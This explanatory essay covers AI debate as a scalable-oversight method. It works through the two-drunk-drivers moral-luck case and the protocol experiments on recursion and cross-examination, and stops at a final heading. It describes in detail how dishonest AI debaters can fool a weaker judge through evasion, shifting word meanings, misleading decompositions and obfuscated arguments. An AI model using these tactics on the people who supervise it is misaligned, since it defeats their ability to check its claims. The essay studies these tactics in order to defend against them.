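# Debate protocols meant to stop simple claims from beating complex true ones, and how far they work for moral questions

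## Why the simpler case can win a debate whether or not it is right

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, decides which has won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a problem with human ratings. Developers often train a model by asking people to rate its behaviour, but the ratings stop being useful once the behaviour is too complicated for a person to assess. An opponent as capable as the model could point out what the person would miss.

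### How a debate runs

Both systems see the question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange follows one line of objection and reply through a very large tree of possible arguments, and the judge only has to assess the point where it ends. If both debaters always choose their best available reply, that one line is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game of Go between two professionals gives an amateur some idea of who is better.

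Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Each therefore has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both behave honestly, but thought this would make matters worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty to reward in advance, so the debaters could settle on lies that sound consistent and both be rewarded.

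The method therefore depends on the hope, stated as the paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, systems that practise against copies of themselves should learn to tell the truth, because lies will lose. Beth Barnes, who had run debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, cautioned in a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan that a single transcript is good evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side raised the available criticisms. The method is valuable for what the model learns over many debates.

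In the original game, both systems may pick the same answer, and neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign the sides, so that an honest debater argues for the better-supported answer and a dishonest debater for a worse one. Irving and colleagues did this in a small test with images of handwritten digits, where the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With six random pixels, the judge identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest one had to name its false digit beforehand, the true digit won 88.9% of the time. When the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge made any wrong guess, the honest debater's average win rate fell to 74.4%.

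In that experiment, the dishonest debater found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that their rules were the cause. Debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the pen stroke, so the honest debater could not refute the lie by showing blank space where an 8 would have had a line. This is a small example of argumentative ease, meaning how little time, text and skill a position needs to persuade a judge, whether or not it is right.

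### Where argumentative ease comes from

At least four things can make one position easier to argue in words than another. A judge has limited attention and is more likely to lose track of an argument with each added step. Words are ambiguous. In a physics debate that Barnes described to Filan, a debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice plus the air bubble inside it, which changed whether the argument worked. A debater who decides how to break up the question can also lead a judge to a wrong answer through claims that are each true, as happened in OpenAI's 2019 experiments with human debaters. Finally, a debater may know that a long argument contains a mistake but be unable to show the judge where it is.

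Limited attention alone can favor the simpler case, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that, whether a case is true or false, the judge follows each step with probability 0.95, independently of the other steps, and that the case fails if the judge misses any step. A two-step case then survives with probability 0.95² ≈ 0.90, and a ten-step case with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. To give the ten-step case the same 90% chance, the judge would have to follow each step with probability of about 0.99.

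Some real judges will accept a step they have not understood, which helps the longer case. Part of the penalty on length is also fair. If each step in a ten-step argument has an independent 5% chance of being false, all ten are true only about 60% of the time, so a judge should trust it less than a two-step argument with equally reliable steps. The penalty is unfair when it falls on sound steps that the judge failed to follow.

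The rules of debate can add to the imbalance. Irving and colleagues want a debater to be able to win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, so that a short exchange can settle a large question. A case with ten necessary steps therefore gives the opponent ten targets. They also doubt that human judges would apply the rule evenly, because a judge may still believe a debater's emotionally convincing point after seeing a weaker one refuted.

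### Two drunk drivers

Moral questions give debaters plenty of emotionally convincing points. Suppose two people leave a bar equally drunk and drive home with equal carelessness. A child steps in front of one car and dies. The other driver meets nobody and gets home safely. Does the driver who killed the child deserve more blame?

Philosophers discuss such pairs as cases of moral luck. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term, expected it to sound like an oxymoron, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004). Many people think that morality in particular should be immune to luck.

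The short case is "yes, one of them killed a child." It needs hardly any argument, but it has a serious defence. In *Moral Luck* (1979), Nagel describes a drunk driver whose car swerves on to the sidewalk and who is morally lucky if nobody is there. He would be to blame for the deaths of any pedestrians he killed, but if the sidewalk is empty, he and everyone else will reproach him far less, although he was exactly as reckless. Nagel denies that this difference is just an emotional reaction after a disaster. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows as she runs up the stairs, before she learns what happened, that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if not.

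Other philosophers have also argued that causing harm can make a person more blameworthy than only risking it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Moore points out that people resent those who cause harm more than those who only risk it, and feel guiltier when they cause harm themselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. Michael Otsuka accepts that people are blameworthy only if they could have avoided blame altogether, but both drivers could have done so by taking a taxi. He argues that a driver who chose to gamble with other people's lives can become more blameworthy when the gamble turns out badly.

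The long case says no. It begins from what the literature calls the Control Principle and takes several steps to reach the drivers:

1. People are open to moral judgement only to the extent that what they are judged for depends on factors under their control. A woman who treads on someone's toes because a third person pushed her is not to blame.
2. Two people therefore deserve the same blame if they differ only in matters that neither of them controlled.
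3. The drivers were equally drunk, made the same decision and drove equally badly.
4. Neither of them controlled whether a child would be in the road.
5. They deserve the same blame.

Opponents can raise several objections, and each needs its own answer. One is that one of the drivers is responsible for a death. Michael Zimmerman replies by distinguishing the scope of responsibility from its degree. Hartman, in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, uses this distinction to argue that a drunk driver who kills someone is responsible for more things than one who doesn't, but is no more blameworthy. An opponent may then object that the law punishes the killer more severely. The law may have reasons for this, such as deterrence, that are unrelated to how much blame anyone deserves.

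Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel a regret that no bystander would feel, but we do not blame him. Two drivers can therefore differ in what they ought to feel without differing in blame. In a further reply, David Enoch describes a basketball coach who must choose which player takes the last shot of a tied game. We judge how rational her choice was by the odds she faced, whether or not the ball goes in, and Enoch asks why moral assessment should work differently.

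That makes five steps and four replies. On the toy figures, a judge would follow all nine with a probability of about 63%.

The long case also has a difficulty, which Hartman shows by adding more characters. One gets just as drunk and gets into her car, but it fails to start. Another would have gone to the party and driven home drunk, but her employer called her in to work. If luck can never affect how much blame a person deserves, both are as blameworthy as the driver who killed someone. Zimmerman accepts that conclusion, but many philosophers do not. They would like to say that luck in the results of an action cannot affect blame, but that other kinds of luck can. Hartman argues that they cannot defend this position by appealing to fairness, because blaming people according to their circumstances or upbringing is no fairer than blaming them according to the results of their actions. He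 argues that demanding complete fairness would leave nobody morally responsible for anything.

So the "yes" side also has a long argument available. It has an advantage in debate because it can often win without using that argument.

Even that advantage depends on presentation. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) begins with almost the same pair of drivers and then reports experiments on how people judge such cases. In one experiment, a mother leaves her two-year-old beside a full bath while she answers the telephone. In one version she returns to find him drowned, and in the other he is standing where she left him. Participants who read only one version judged the unlucky mother more harshly, but when people saw both, the vast majority blamed the two mothers equally. The harsher verdict seems to have come from hindsight. Participants who knew of the harm thought it had been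 more likely all along, and so thought the agent more negligent.

A debater arguing for "yes" would do well to keep the judge's attention on the dead child, and one arguing for "no" to compare the two drivers in the first sentence. "They did exactly the same thing" is as short as "one of them killed a child." Debaters can also exploit ambiguity. Kneer and Machery found that the outcome affected judgements about punishment significantly more than judgements about blame. A debater who slides from "deserves more blame" to "deserves more punishment" is therefore defending an easier claim, and a tired judge may not notice the change.

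### Which advantages a protocol should remove

The experiments show what people believe about blame under different conditions, but not who is right, and neither of the philosophers who made the problem famous fully sided with one view. Nagel thinks Kant was wrong to treat results as morally irrelevant, yet he refuses to discard the condition of control as a faulty generalisation, because it still seems correct in each new case. He observes that the judgements it undermines come back as soon as the argument is over. Williams, in a later postscript discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepted that resistance to luck is built into morality, and concluded that morality is not the supreme value people had taken it for. None of the protocols in the following sections should assume that the long case about the drivers is the true one.

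A debate protocol should not reward length, because simple claims are often true and an elaborate argument can be a rationalisation for a conclusion somebody already wanted. A careless driver who kills a child has a strong motive to accept the Control Principle, which holds that people can be blamed only for what they control, while an equally careless driver who gets home safely has just as strong a motive to believe that results are what count. Simplicity usually earns a scientific theory some credit, but a London Review of Books review of Bernard Williams's *Moral Luck* remarks that it no longer seems a virtue in thinking about difficult moral problems, and asks why. If that is right, a moral argument deserves no bonus for being short, though it deserves no penalty either.

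A good protocol would remove only a position's unearned advantages, those that come from a sound step the judge couldn't follow, a word that changed its meaning, a framing that went unchallenged, or an error nobody could find in time. Telling earned advantages from unearned ones is much harder in moral debates than it was with the digits, where Irving and colleagues could check every successful lie against a label. They expected readers to doubt that debate would work for complex moral questions even if it worked for pictures, and asked whether argument can move people away from moral sentiments that are wrong to begin with. Nobody has a label for the two drivers, so attempts to measure a judge's bias have to begin with other kinds of questions.

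## Narrowing the debate to one disputed step

With the toy figures for a judge's attention, a ten-step case does worse than a two-step case because the judge has to follow every step. Recursion, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, removes most of that work. One debater splits a claim into smaller subclaims that support it, and the opponent picks one to dispute. The debaters then split that subclaim, and so on until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to decide. The judge rules only on that last claim. A judge who follows any given step with probability 0.95 therefore has the same chance of following the deciding one, whether the case had two steps or ten.

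### How debaters split a claim

Splitting a claim into subclaims is useful only with a rule for combining the answers about the subclaims into an answer about the larger claim. The subclaims and the rule together make up a decomposition. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) assumes that everyone agrees on a simple rule before the debate starts. The classic rule is that a claim is true if all its subclaims are true, and false otherwise. Under this rule, a false claim must have at least one false subclaim, and an opponent who can find it can focus the debate on it.

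Irving and colleagues think most long arguments are long because they branch into many smaller ones, and a debate needs to follow only one branch. A long calculation has no branches, but debaters can still cut it in half. Suppose Alice states the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. She must also state the result after step 512. If her final answer is wrong, there is an error in at least one half, and Bob says which half to examine. Alice then states the result at the midpoint of that half, and Bob chooses again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

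The judge may not need to know the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma, and they continue until they disagree about one small inference. That inference might be that the "free functor" is unique because it is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor" and both of those are unique. Someone who has never seen these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. Alice can't switch to attacking another lemma, because she has committed to a location for the first mistake. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this, and asked whether people are good at checking inferences full of words they don't understand.

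### What the theory guarantees

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to show how much a weak judge could achieve this way. They replaced the human judge with a program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this program can solve only fairly easy problems. If an AI may show it a solution, it can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Adding an opponent further widens the range of problems it can settle, because Alice now wins only if she can make a statement that the judge would accept whatever Bob said in reply. Each further exchange adds another requirement of this kind.

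If the number of exchanges can also grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the perfect move in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. For any problem in the class, there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally. This result guarantees both completeness, which means that an honest debater with the right answer can win, and soundness, which means that an opponent can beat a debater with a wrong one.

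The judge doesn't have to read much, either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of transcript bits a judge must inspect grows at most logarithmically with the size of the circuit that would compute the answer. Doubling the circuit's size therefore raises this upper limit by only a fixed number of bits.

The PSPACE theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect any trainable system to solve everything in PSPACE. Even if a winning honest strategy exists, training still has to find it, which is why *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should centre on learning.

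### Physics puzzles and evasive debaters

In 2019 a team at OpenAI that included Barnes, Christiano and Irving tried debate with people in all the roles. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Debaters who understood the physics argued for a right and a wrong answer in front of judges who did not. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They wanted dishonest answers to be at a clear and systematic disadvantage, so it was not enough for judges to do slightly better than guessing.

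In the first debates, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team had planned to use online workers as judges but worried that they would rush, so it switched to able, motivated judges who could question the debaters. The debates remained unreliable even when these judges spent about an hour on them.

In theory, an honest debater can always concentrate on the flaw in the other side's case, but in these debates the dishonest side kept avoiding scrutiny. When asked an awkward question, a dishonest debater would pretend not to understand it or complain that it was too vague, then ask a new question instead. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Both sides often ended up repeating the most persuasive parts of their cases. A dishonest debater could also break the problem down in a misleading way, which left the honest debater attacking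 that breakdown instead of building a case.

The team responded by making the narrowing compulsory:

1. Both debaters state their answers at the same time, each with supporting subclaims.
2. Each then raises objections to the other's case, again at the same time.
3. The debaters concede some objections and contest others.
4. One contested claim, together with the objection to it, becomes the whole subject of the next round.
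5. When no contested objection is left, or the debate has reached its maximum depth, the judge decides who is right about the final claim and objection.

The judge may look back at earlier rounds for context but should rule only on the last one. The judge also assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest, and so accepts anything both agree on. This assumption may be false in a real debate, but the team reasoned that if honesty beats every dishonest strategy under it, then honesty is the best way to play.

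Stating both cases at once prevents either side from setting the framework first. It doesn't stop a debater from making several true claims that are misleading together, so the team later added a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. An honest debater can make that question the subject of the next round. The team also deducted a small part of debaters' scores for choosing where the debate went next, because a dishonest debater could otherwise return to the same question indefinitely.

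The team did most of this testing itself, with members looking for ways to break each set of rules. The tests show how particular dishonest strategies work and how to block them, but they do not measure how often judges get the answer right in general. Experimenters also still use free-text debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AI debaters had three rounds to defend an assigned statement and were told to combine logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric. The instructions did not limit them to one disputed point.

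### Counting the primes up to 20

OpenAI's team illustrated its rules with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The right answer is eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater says nine. Both answers are equally simple, and a judge who hasn't counted has no reason to prefer either.

| Round | Dishonest claim | Honest objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are nine primes up to 20 | There are eight |
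| 2 | There are five primes up to 10 | There are four |
| 3 | There are two primes between 5 and 10 | There is one |

To reach nine, the dishonest debater can claim five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The second count is correct, so the honest debater objects to the first. The dishonest debater must then split the five into two counts, and claims three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. The first of these is correct, so the honest debater objects to the second. The judge checks the numbers from 6 to 10 and finds only one prime, 7.

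If the dishonest debater had chosen counts that did not add up, the honest debater could have objected to the split. The dishonest debater's one remaining defence is that "between" is ambiguous. If it includes 5, the last range contains two primes, but then the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice. The team dealt with such ambiguity by letting debaters question separate copies of their opponents.

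Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes up to 2ⁿ. Each round halves the range, so n rounds are enough to reach a single number. For the primes up to about a million, 20 rounds are enough, and the judge only has to do some simple arithmetic and test whether one number is prime.

The honest debater must do far more work than the judge. To know which half to dispute, it must know the true count for at least one half in every round. For numbers up to 2ⁿ, the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps. When n is 200, that is about 10³⁰ steps, although the judge would need only 200 rounds. The theorem assumes that the honest debater can do this work.

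### Errors that neither debater can find

Debaters with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. OpenAI's team found that a dishonest debater can create this situation on purpose. A false argument is called obfuscated if both debaters know it contains an error but neither can find it with feasible effort.

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. Fast tests show that it is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers), but nobody has found those numbers. Suppose the honest debater says that it has smaller prime factors, citing the result of such a test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater denies it and makes two subclaims: RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X, and it has none above X. The dishonest debater chooses X so that both subclaims look equally suspicious.

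At least one of the claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably identify a false one at every split could factor the number. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same of the proof about the test.

A judge might see through this trick, because checking a proof about a known test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence that the proof is sound. The team also gave a general recipe that leaves no such clue. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks some claim A that seems equally likely to be true or false, then offers two subclaims, "A" and "if A, then F". Together they imply F, and exactly one of them is false. If A is false, the error is in the first subclaim, and the second is true because logicians count "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false. If A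 is true, the error is in the second, because F is false. The debater can split both subclaims in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims with a single error among them. An opponent who guesses at each split has one chance in 1,024 of reaching it.

A sound argument with 1,024 steps looks almost the same as an obfuscated one to a judge who checks one step and finds nothing wrong. Judges who trust every long argument in which the opponent can't find an error will accept obfuscated ones, but if they distrust such arguments, complex true cases will lose again.

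The team believed it could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics puzzles it was studying. In one debate, Barnes played both sides. As the dishonest debater, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle to argue that one pipe would squirt water farther than another. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. The honest side also had a simpler argument, that such a result would make perpetual motion possible. A judge might well have preferred this simpler, true case, but only by comparing the overall strength of two large arguments, which the rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

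*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the weakness as a way to break an easy question into hard subclaims, and proposes a protocol in which the opponent assigns probabilities to those subclaims. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues thought it was still unclear whether debate would work when the debaters have limited computing power. OpenAI's team concluded that judges can rely on a large argument only if random checking would catch it if it were wrong, either because it has few enough steps or because it stays correct unless many of them are wrong.

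### Judging a step without its context

Even when a debater can find the bad step, the judge may assess it wrongly after seeing too little of the argument. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. Ought accepted a claim only if the judges thought every step likely to hold.

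Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones under the most favourable way of combining the judges' estimates. Ought chose the settings afterwards, giving priority to avoiding false acceptances. With other settings, accuracy fell as low as 55%, because judges disagreed widely about the same steps. The method is better at catching false claims than at recognising true ones, partly because one doubtful step is enough to reject a claim. When Ought examined 12 true claims that the method had rejected under another setting, the evidence for six was too ambiguous or indirect to fit into a small set of steps.

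Missing context also made some false claims look true. One was that a film was about a group of high-school activists, supported by quotations in which Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats". He was describing immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through his review, so no single 200-character quotation could correct the impression.

Some philosophers think moral reasons depend on context in a similar way. According to holism about reasons, a view that Jonathan Dancy has done most to develop, a fact that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason for the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but if you have just taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue,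 it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason against it, but may be a reason for it if you want to protest against an intrusive law.

### The two drivers under these rules

Recursion helps with part of the dispute about the two drunk drivers. The "yes" debater can no longer win by pointing to the dead child, because they must now support their short case with two subclaims. The first is that one driver killed a child and the other did not. The second is that someone who kills through recklessness deserves more blame than someone equally reckless who harms nobody. The "no" debater can concede the first subclaim and object to the second.

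In the five-step case for "no", nobody disputes that the drivers were equally drunk or that neither controlled whether a child would be in the road. The "yes" debater objects only to the Control Principle, which limits blame to what people control. Both cases depend on whether an uncontrolled result can add to a person's blame. Once the debate focuses on that question, the five-step case is not at a disadvantage for its length, and the "yes" debater has to state the premise that the shorter case left out.

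That final question is short but still not easy to answer. The "yes" debater might next cite Hartman's example of a drunk driver whose car won't start. The Control Principle implies that this driver is as blameworthy as the one who killed a child. A judge can check that this conclusion follows from the principle, but still has to decide whether to accept the conclusion or reject the principle.

The wording of the last claim also matters, because Kneer and Machery's participants judged the unlucky mother more harshly when they could not compare her with the lucky one. If the debate narrows to "did killing the child make this driver more blameworthy?", the judge sees only that driver, without a lucky driver for comparison.

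Holism also makes a subclaim hard to judge on its own. Williams's blameless lorry driver also killed a child, so if causing a death ever adds to blame, it seems to do so only when the person was at fault. A judge who sees only the subclaim "causing a death adds to blame" may reject it with the lorry driver in mind, or accept it with the drunk driver in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes one response that treats a reason and all the circumstances that affect it as a single, larger "whole" reason. A debater could do the same by writing the relevant circumstances into the subclaim. But each addition makes the subclaim longer, and with enough of them it becomes the original question again.

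The "no" side faces a similar problem. It supports the Control Principle with the case of the woman pushed on to someone's toes. A holist can agree that her lack of control excuses her and still deny that lack of control matters in the same way for the drivers. Philosophers who think that moral judgement does not depend on principles often argue by comparing cases, but for them a simpler case shows only how things may be in a harder one, so the comparison doesn't supply the fixed rule that a decomposition needs.

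Holism doesn't prove that no rule exists. Its critics reply that the way context changes a reason could follow a pattern that someone could write down. If they are right, a debater could include the pattern in the decomposition, though the argument would be longer.

The debaters can also dispute how to weigh the considerations. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise how all the considerations balance, so that the other can challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but are unsure about other cases. For arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent could attack a weak one only if the debater had overstated that confidence.

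*A Holist Balance Scale* (Tucker, 2022) offers a way to keep addition even if holism is true. Dancy had objected that weighing reasons on a scale treats each one like a kilogram of butter, which weighs the same whatever else is in the pan. Tucker replies that we can first settle how much each reason weighs in its context, and only then add. A promise may weigh a great deal if it was made freely and nothing if it was coerced. If helping either of two people would count for 10 units but helping both counts for only 18, then each benefit weighs less in the presence of the other, and the weights still add up.

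A debater could therefore claim that, given how recklessly the driver behaved, the child's death adds a certain amount to the blame. The opponent could use OpenAI's extra question about the whole round to dispute that amount or the total. But the debaters would need evidence for the weights. Tucker proposes inferring the weights of reasons from which acts are permissible. Debaters could do this with cases they agree on, but not with the two drivers, because they are arguing about the verdict in that case.

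A holist may also deny that any finite rule combines reasons into verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Selim Berker argues that a holist who denies this can no longer explain what it means for a fact to count in favour of an act. If Berker is right, people who talk of weighing reasons are committed to some rule, and debaters can argue about what it is. If he is wrong, the last claim may have to be the whole comparison between the drivers, and recursion will only have removed the points nobody disputed. Buhl and colleagues avoid such questions by limiting their proposal to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excluding those that involve value judgements.

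## Cross-examining separate copies of a debater

Narrowing a debate to one claim is of little use if a debater can change what the claim means. OpenAI's team found this problem after it made narrowing compulsory. A dishonest debater would argue that an ambiguous claim X was true and that X implied the conclusion, although no single reading of X made both statements true. The dishonest debater defended a true reading of X when the honest debater disputed that X was true, and switched to a false reading when the honest debater disputed that X implied the conclusion. *Writeup*, the team's report on its experiments, likens this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

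The judge can't rule against every ambiguous debater, because honest debaters are ambiguous too. Each debater had 250 characters for an argument, too few to define many of the concepts. A debater who switches meanings gains an unearned advantage, because the switch can take only a word or two, while the opponent needs several sentences to explain it.

### The melting iceberg

One physics debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

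Some invented figures show the trick. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. If the ice weighs 900 grams and the air almost nothing, together they push aside 900 cubic centimetres, say 700 by the ice and 200 by the air. Once the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 900 cubic centimetres of it are below the waterline.

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Volume below the waterline before | Volume after | "Its displacement increases" | "So the water spills over" |
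|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice alone | 700 cm³ | 900 cm³ | True | Does not follow |
| Ice and air | 900 cm³ | 900 cm³ | False | Would follow |

The total stays the same, so the water level does too. An honest debater can try to explain that the opponent used one meaning to show that displacement increases and another to show that the water spills. OpenAI's team found that this worked sometimes but not reliably, and expected it to work less well with concepts that judges found harder than volume.

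The phrase also had more than two readings. "Displacement" could include the air that the iceberg pushes aside above the water, and "weight" could mean mass times gravity or that force minus the small upward push of the air. A debater who had to abandon one reading could often find another.

### Questioning a copy that has not seen the attack

Asking the opponent what it meant does not help much if it already knows which part of its argument is under attack. It can choose whichever meaning protects that part. In cross-examination, the debater puts the question to a copy of the opponent that lacks this knowledge:

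1. The honest debater picks an earlier statement by the opponent and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. The experimenters copy the opponent as it was just after making that statement. The copy has seen nothing that came later.
3. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters. The honest debater can repeat the question to several fresh copies, perhaps ten, which cannot communicate with each other.
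4. If the copies usually give the same meaning, the honest debater quotes one of their answers and attacks whichever part of the argument that meaning makes false.
5. If their answers conflict, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

All this happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can ask the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or the volume of ice alone. If the copy answers "ice alone", the honest debater can accept that the displacement increases and deny that the water spills over. If it answers "ice and air", the honest debater can deny that the displacement increases, because the air has escaped rather than sunk lower. If the copy rejects both meanings, the honest debater can rephrase the question and, if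 the copy still won't commit to an answer, quote the refusal.

In the debate about primes up to 20, a copy of the dishonest debater said that "between 5 and 10" excluded 5, which left its last count one prime short.

Debaters can also use cross-examination before a dispute begins, to find out which claims both sides accept. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a debater can erase the opponent's memory of the current context, ask whether a proposition is true, and take the answer back into the main debate.

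A dishonest debater might try to stay vague throughout, but OpenAI's team replied that a debater who does this can argue for very little. If a copy of the dishonest debater has refused to say whether a claim is true, the honest debater can quote that refusal as soon as the dishonest one relies on the claim. The team was hopeful about this, but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

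### Why copies raise the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP

Halving a long calculation works if debaters can state the result at each midpoint exactly, but in some calculations the intermediate state is longer than the whole debate. A debater can then describe it only roughly, and the description may fit the first half of the calculation on one reading and the second half on another. No single reading fits both halves, but there may be too many readings for the honest debater to rule out one at a time. This is the iceberg trick on a larger scale, and it is one way to see why ordinary debate cannot go beyond PSPACE.

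OpenAI's team proved that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, a larger class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, roughly 2ⁿ steps for a question of length n. The solution may be exponentially long, so the judge cannot read it.

For example, suppose a short rule describes which of the 2⁴⁰ countries (about a trillion) on a map share a border. Alice says that three colours are enough to give every pair of neighbours different colours, and Bob disagrees. Nobody could read out a trillion colours in a debate, but if Alice is wrong, any colouring she has in mind must give two neighbours the same colour. Bob picks such a pair and asks one copy of Alice for the first country's colour and another copy for the second's. If both answer "red", the judge can see that Alice is wrong.

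Bob needs two copies because a single copy that heard both questions could make up two different colours. If Alice's copies answered at random, Bob could ask several of them about the same country until two disagreed. If Alice is right, Bob will never find a contradiction as long as her copies agree on which valid colouring to use, such as the first in alphabetical order.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* treats such results as lower bounds, so debate with cross-examination may be able to settle even harder problems. Later papers use cross-examination differently. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the judge uses it to check one step of an argument that a debater has written out in full.

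To find one bad border among a trillion countries, Bob has to know how Alice's copies would answer. OpenAI's team assumed that he does, because the two debaters are copies of one model, so each knows what the other knows. If an opponent's answers vary, the debater is supposed to know how often the opponent would give each one.

This assumption is doubtful. Two copies of a model arguing opposite sides of a question may each focus on their own case and learn little about the other. Developers might get closer to what the proof requires by building both debaters on one network, so that they share its internal calculations, or by giving them tools for looking inside each other. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) combines such tools with cross-examination, and suggests that debaters should be able to inspect their opponents as they were at any earlier point.

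The proof also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. OpenAI's team later concluded that if debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, judges can trust debate only on a much smaller class of problems called MA. For these problems, a judge could confirm the right answer from one written argument of manageable length and some random checks. Cross-examination forces a debater to commit to a meaning, but it does not help an opponent who cannot find the error once the meaning is clear.

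### Two versions for human players

Experimenters can't copy a person, so OpenAI's team devised two substitutes. The first is backtracking. If Bob answers a question about an earlier statement in a way Alice did not expect, the players return to the round where he made the statement. Bob confirms what he meant, and they replay the debate from there. Alice can now choose different moves. Once they finish a debate without backtracking, both must have been able to predict every answer they wanted to use, so the effect is the same as if they had committed to their answers at the start.

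A losing player could keep backtracking so that the debate never ended. The team relied on the players' good faith to prevent this, which it thought was reasonable when humans were testing a mechanism intended for machines. The players also had to tell each other enough about their views to avoid constant surprises.

The second version uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners, Ann and Ben, wait outside. The debaters can write notes about what they mean, and the judge doesn't see these notes. Suppose Bob is asked about a statement from round 2, and Alice suspects that he has explained it to suit what happened later. If she issues a challenge, Ben reads the debate and the notes up to round 2 and answers the same question. Ann then reads the whole debate so far, along with both answers, and guesses which is Ben's. If she is right, Alice's team wins. If Bob has been changing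 his meaning, his answer should fit the later debate in a way that Ben's does not.

The team had not tested this version, and it has a serious flaw. If Bob is honest and Ben gives much the same answer, Ann can only guess, and she will be right half the time. A debater with less than an even chance of persuading the judge therefore does better by making a baseless challenge. Dishonest debaters should win less than 10% of debates under the team's target for judges' accuracy, but they could win about half by challenging every time.

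One suggested repair uses only yes-or-no questions and lets Alice win if Bob and Ben answer differently. A baseless challenge would then fail whenever an honest pair agreed. But Alice could ask a question so obscure that honest partners might easily disagree, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. A dishonest pair could also agree beforehand to always answer "yes". The organisers could prevent that by secretly reversing the question for one of them, but only if the question is easy to reverse without the partners noticing.

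### A game that may have no equilibrium

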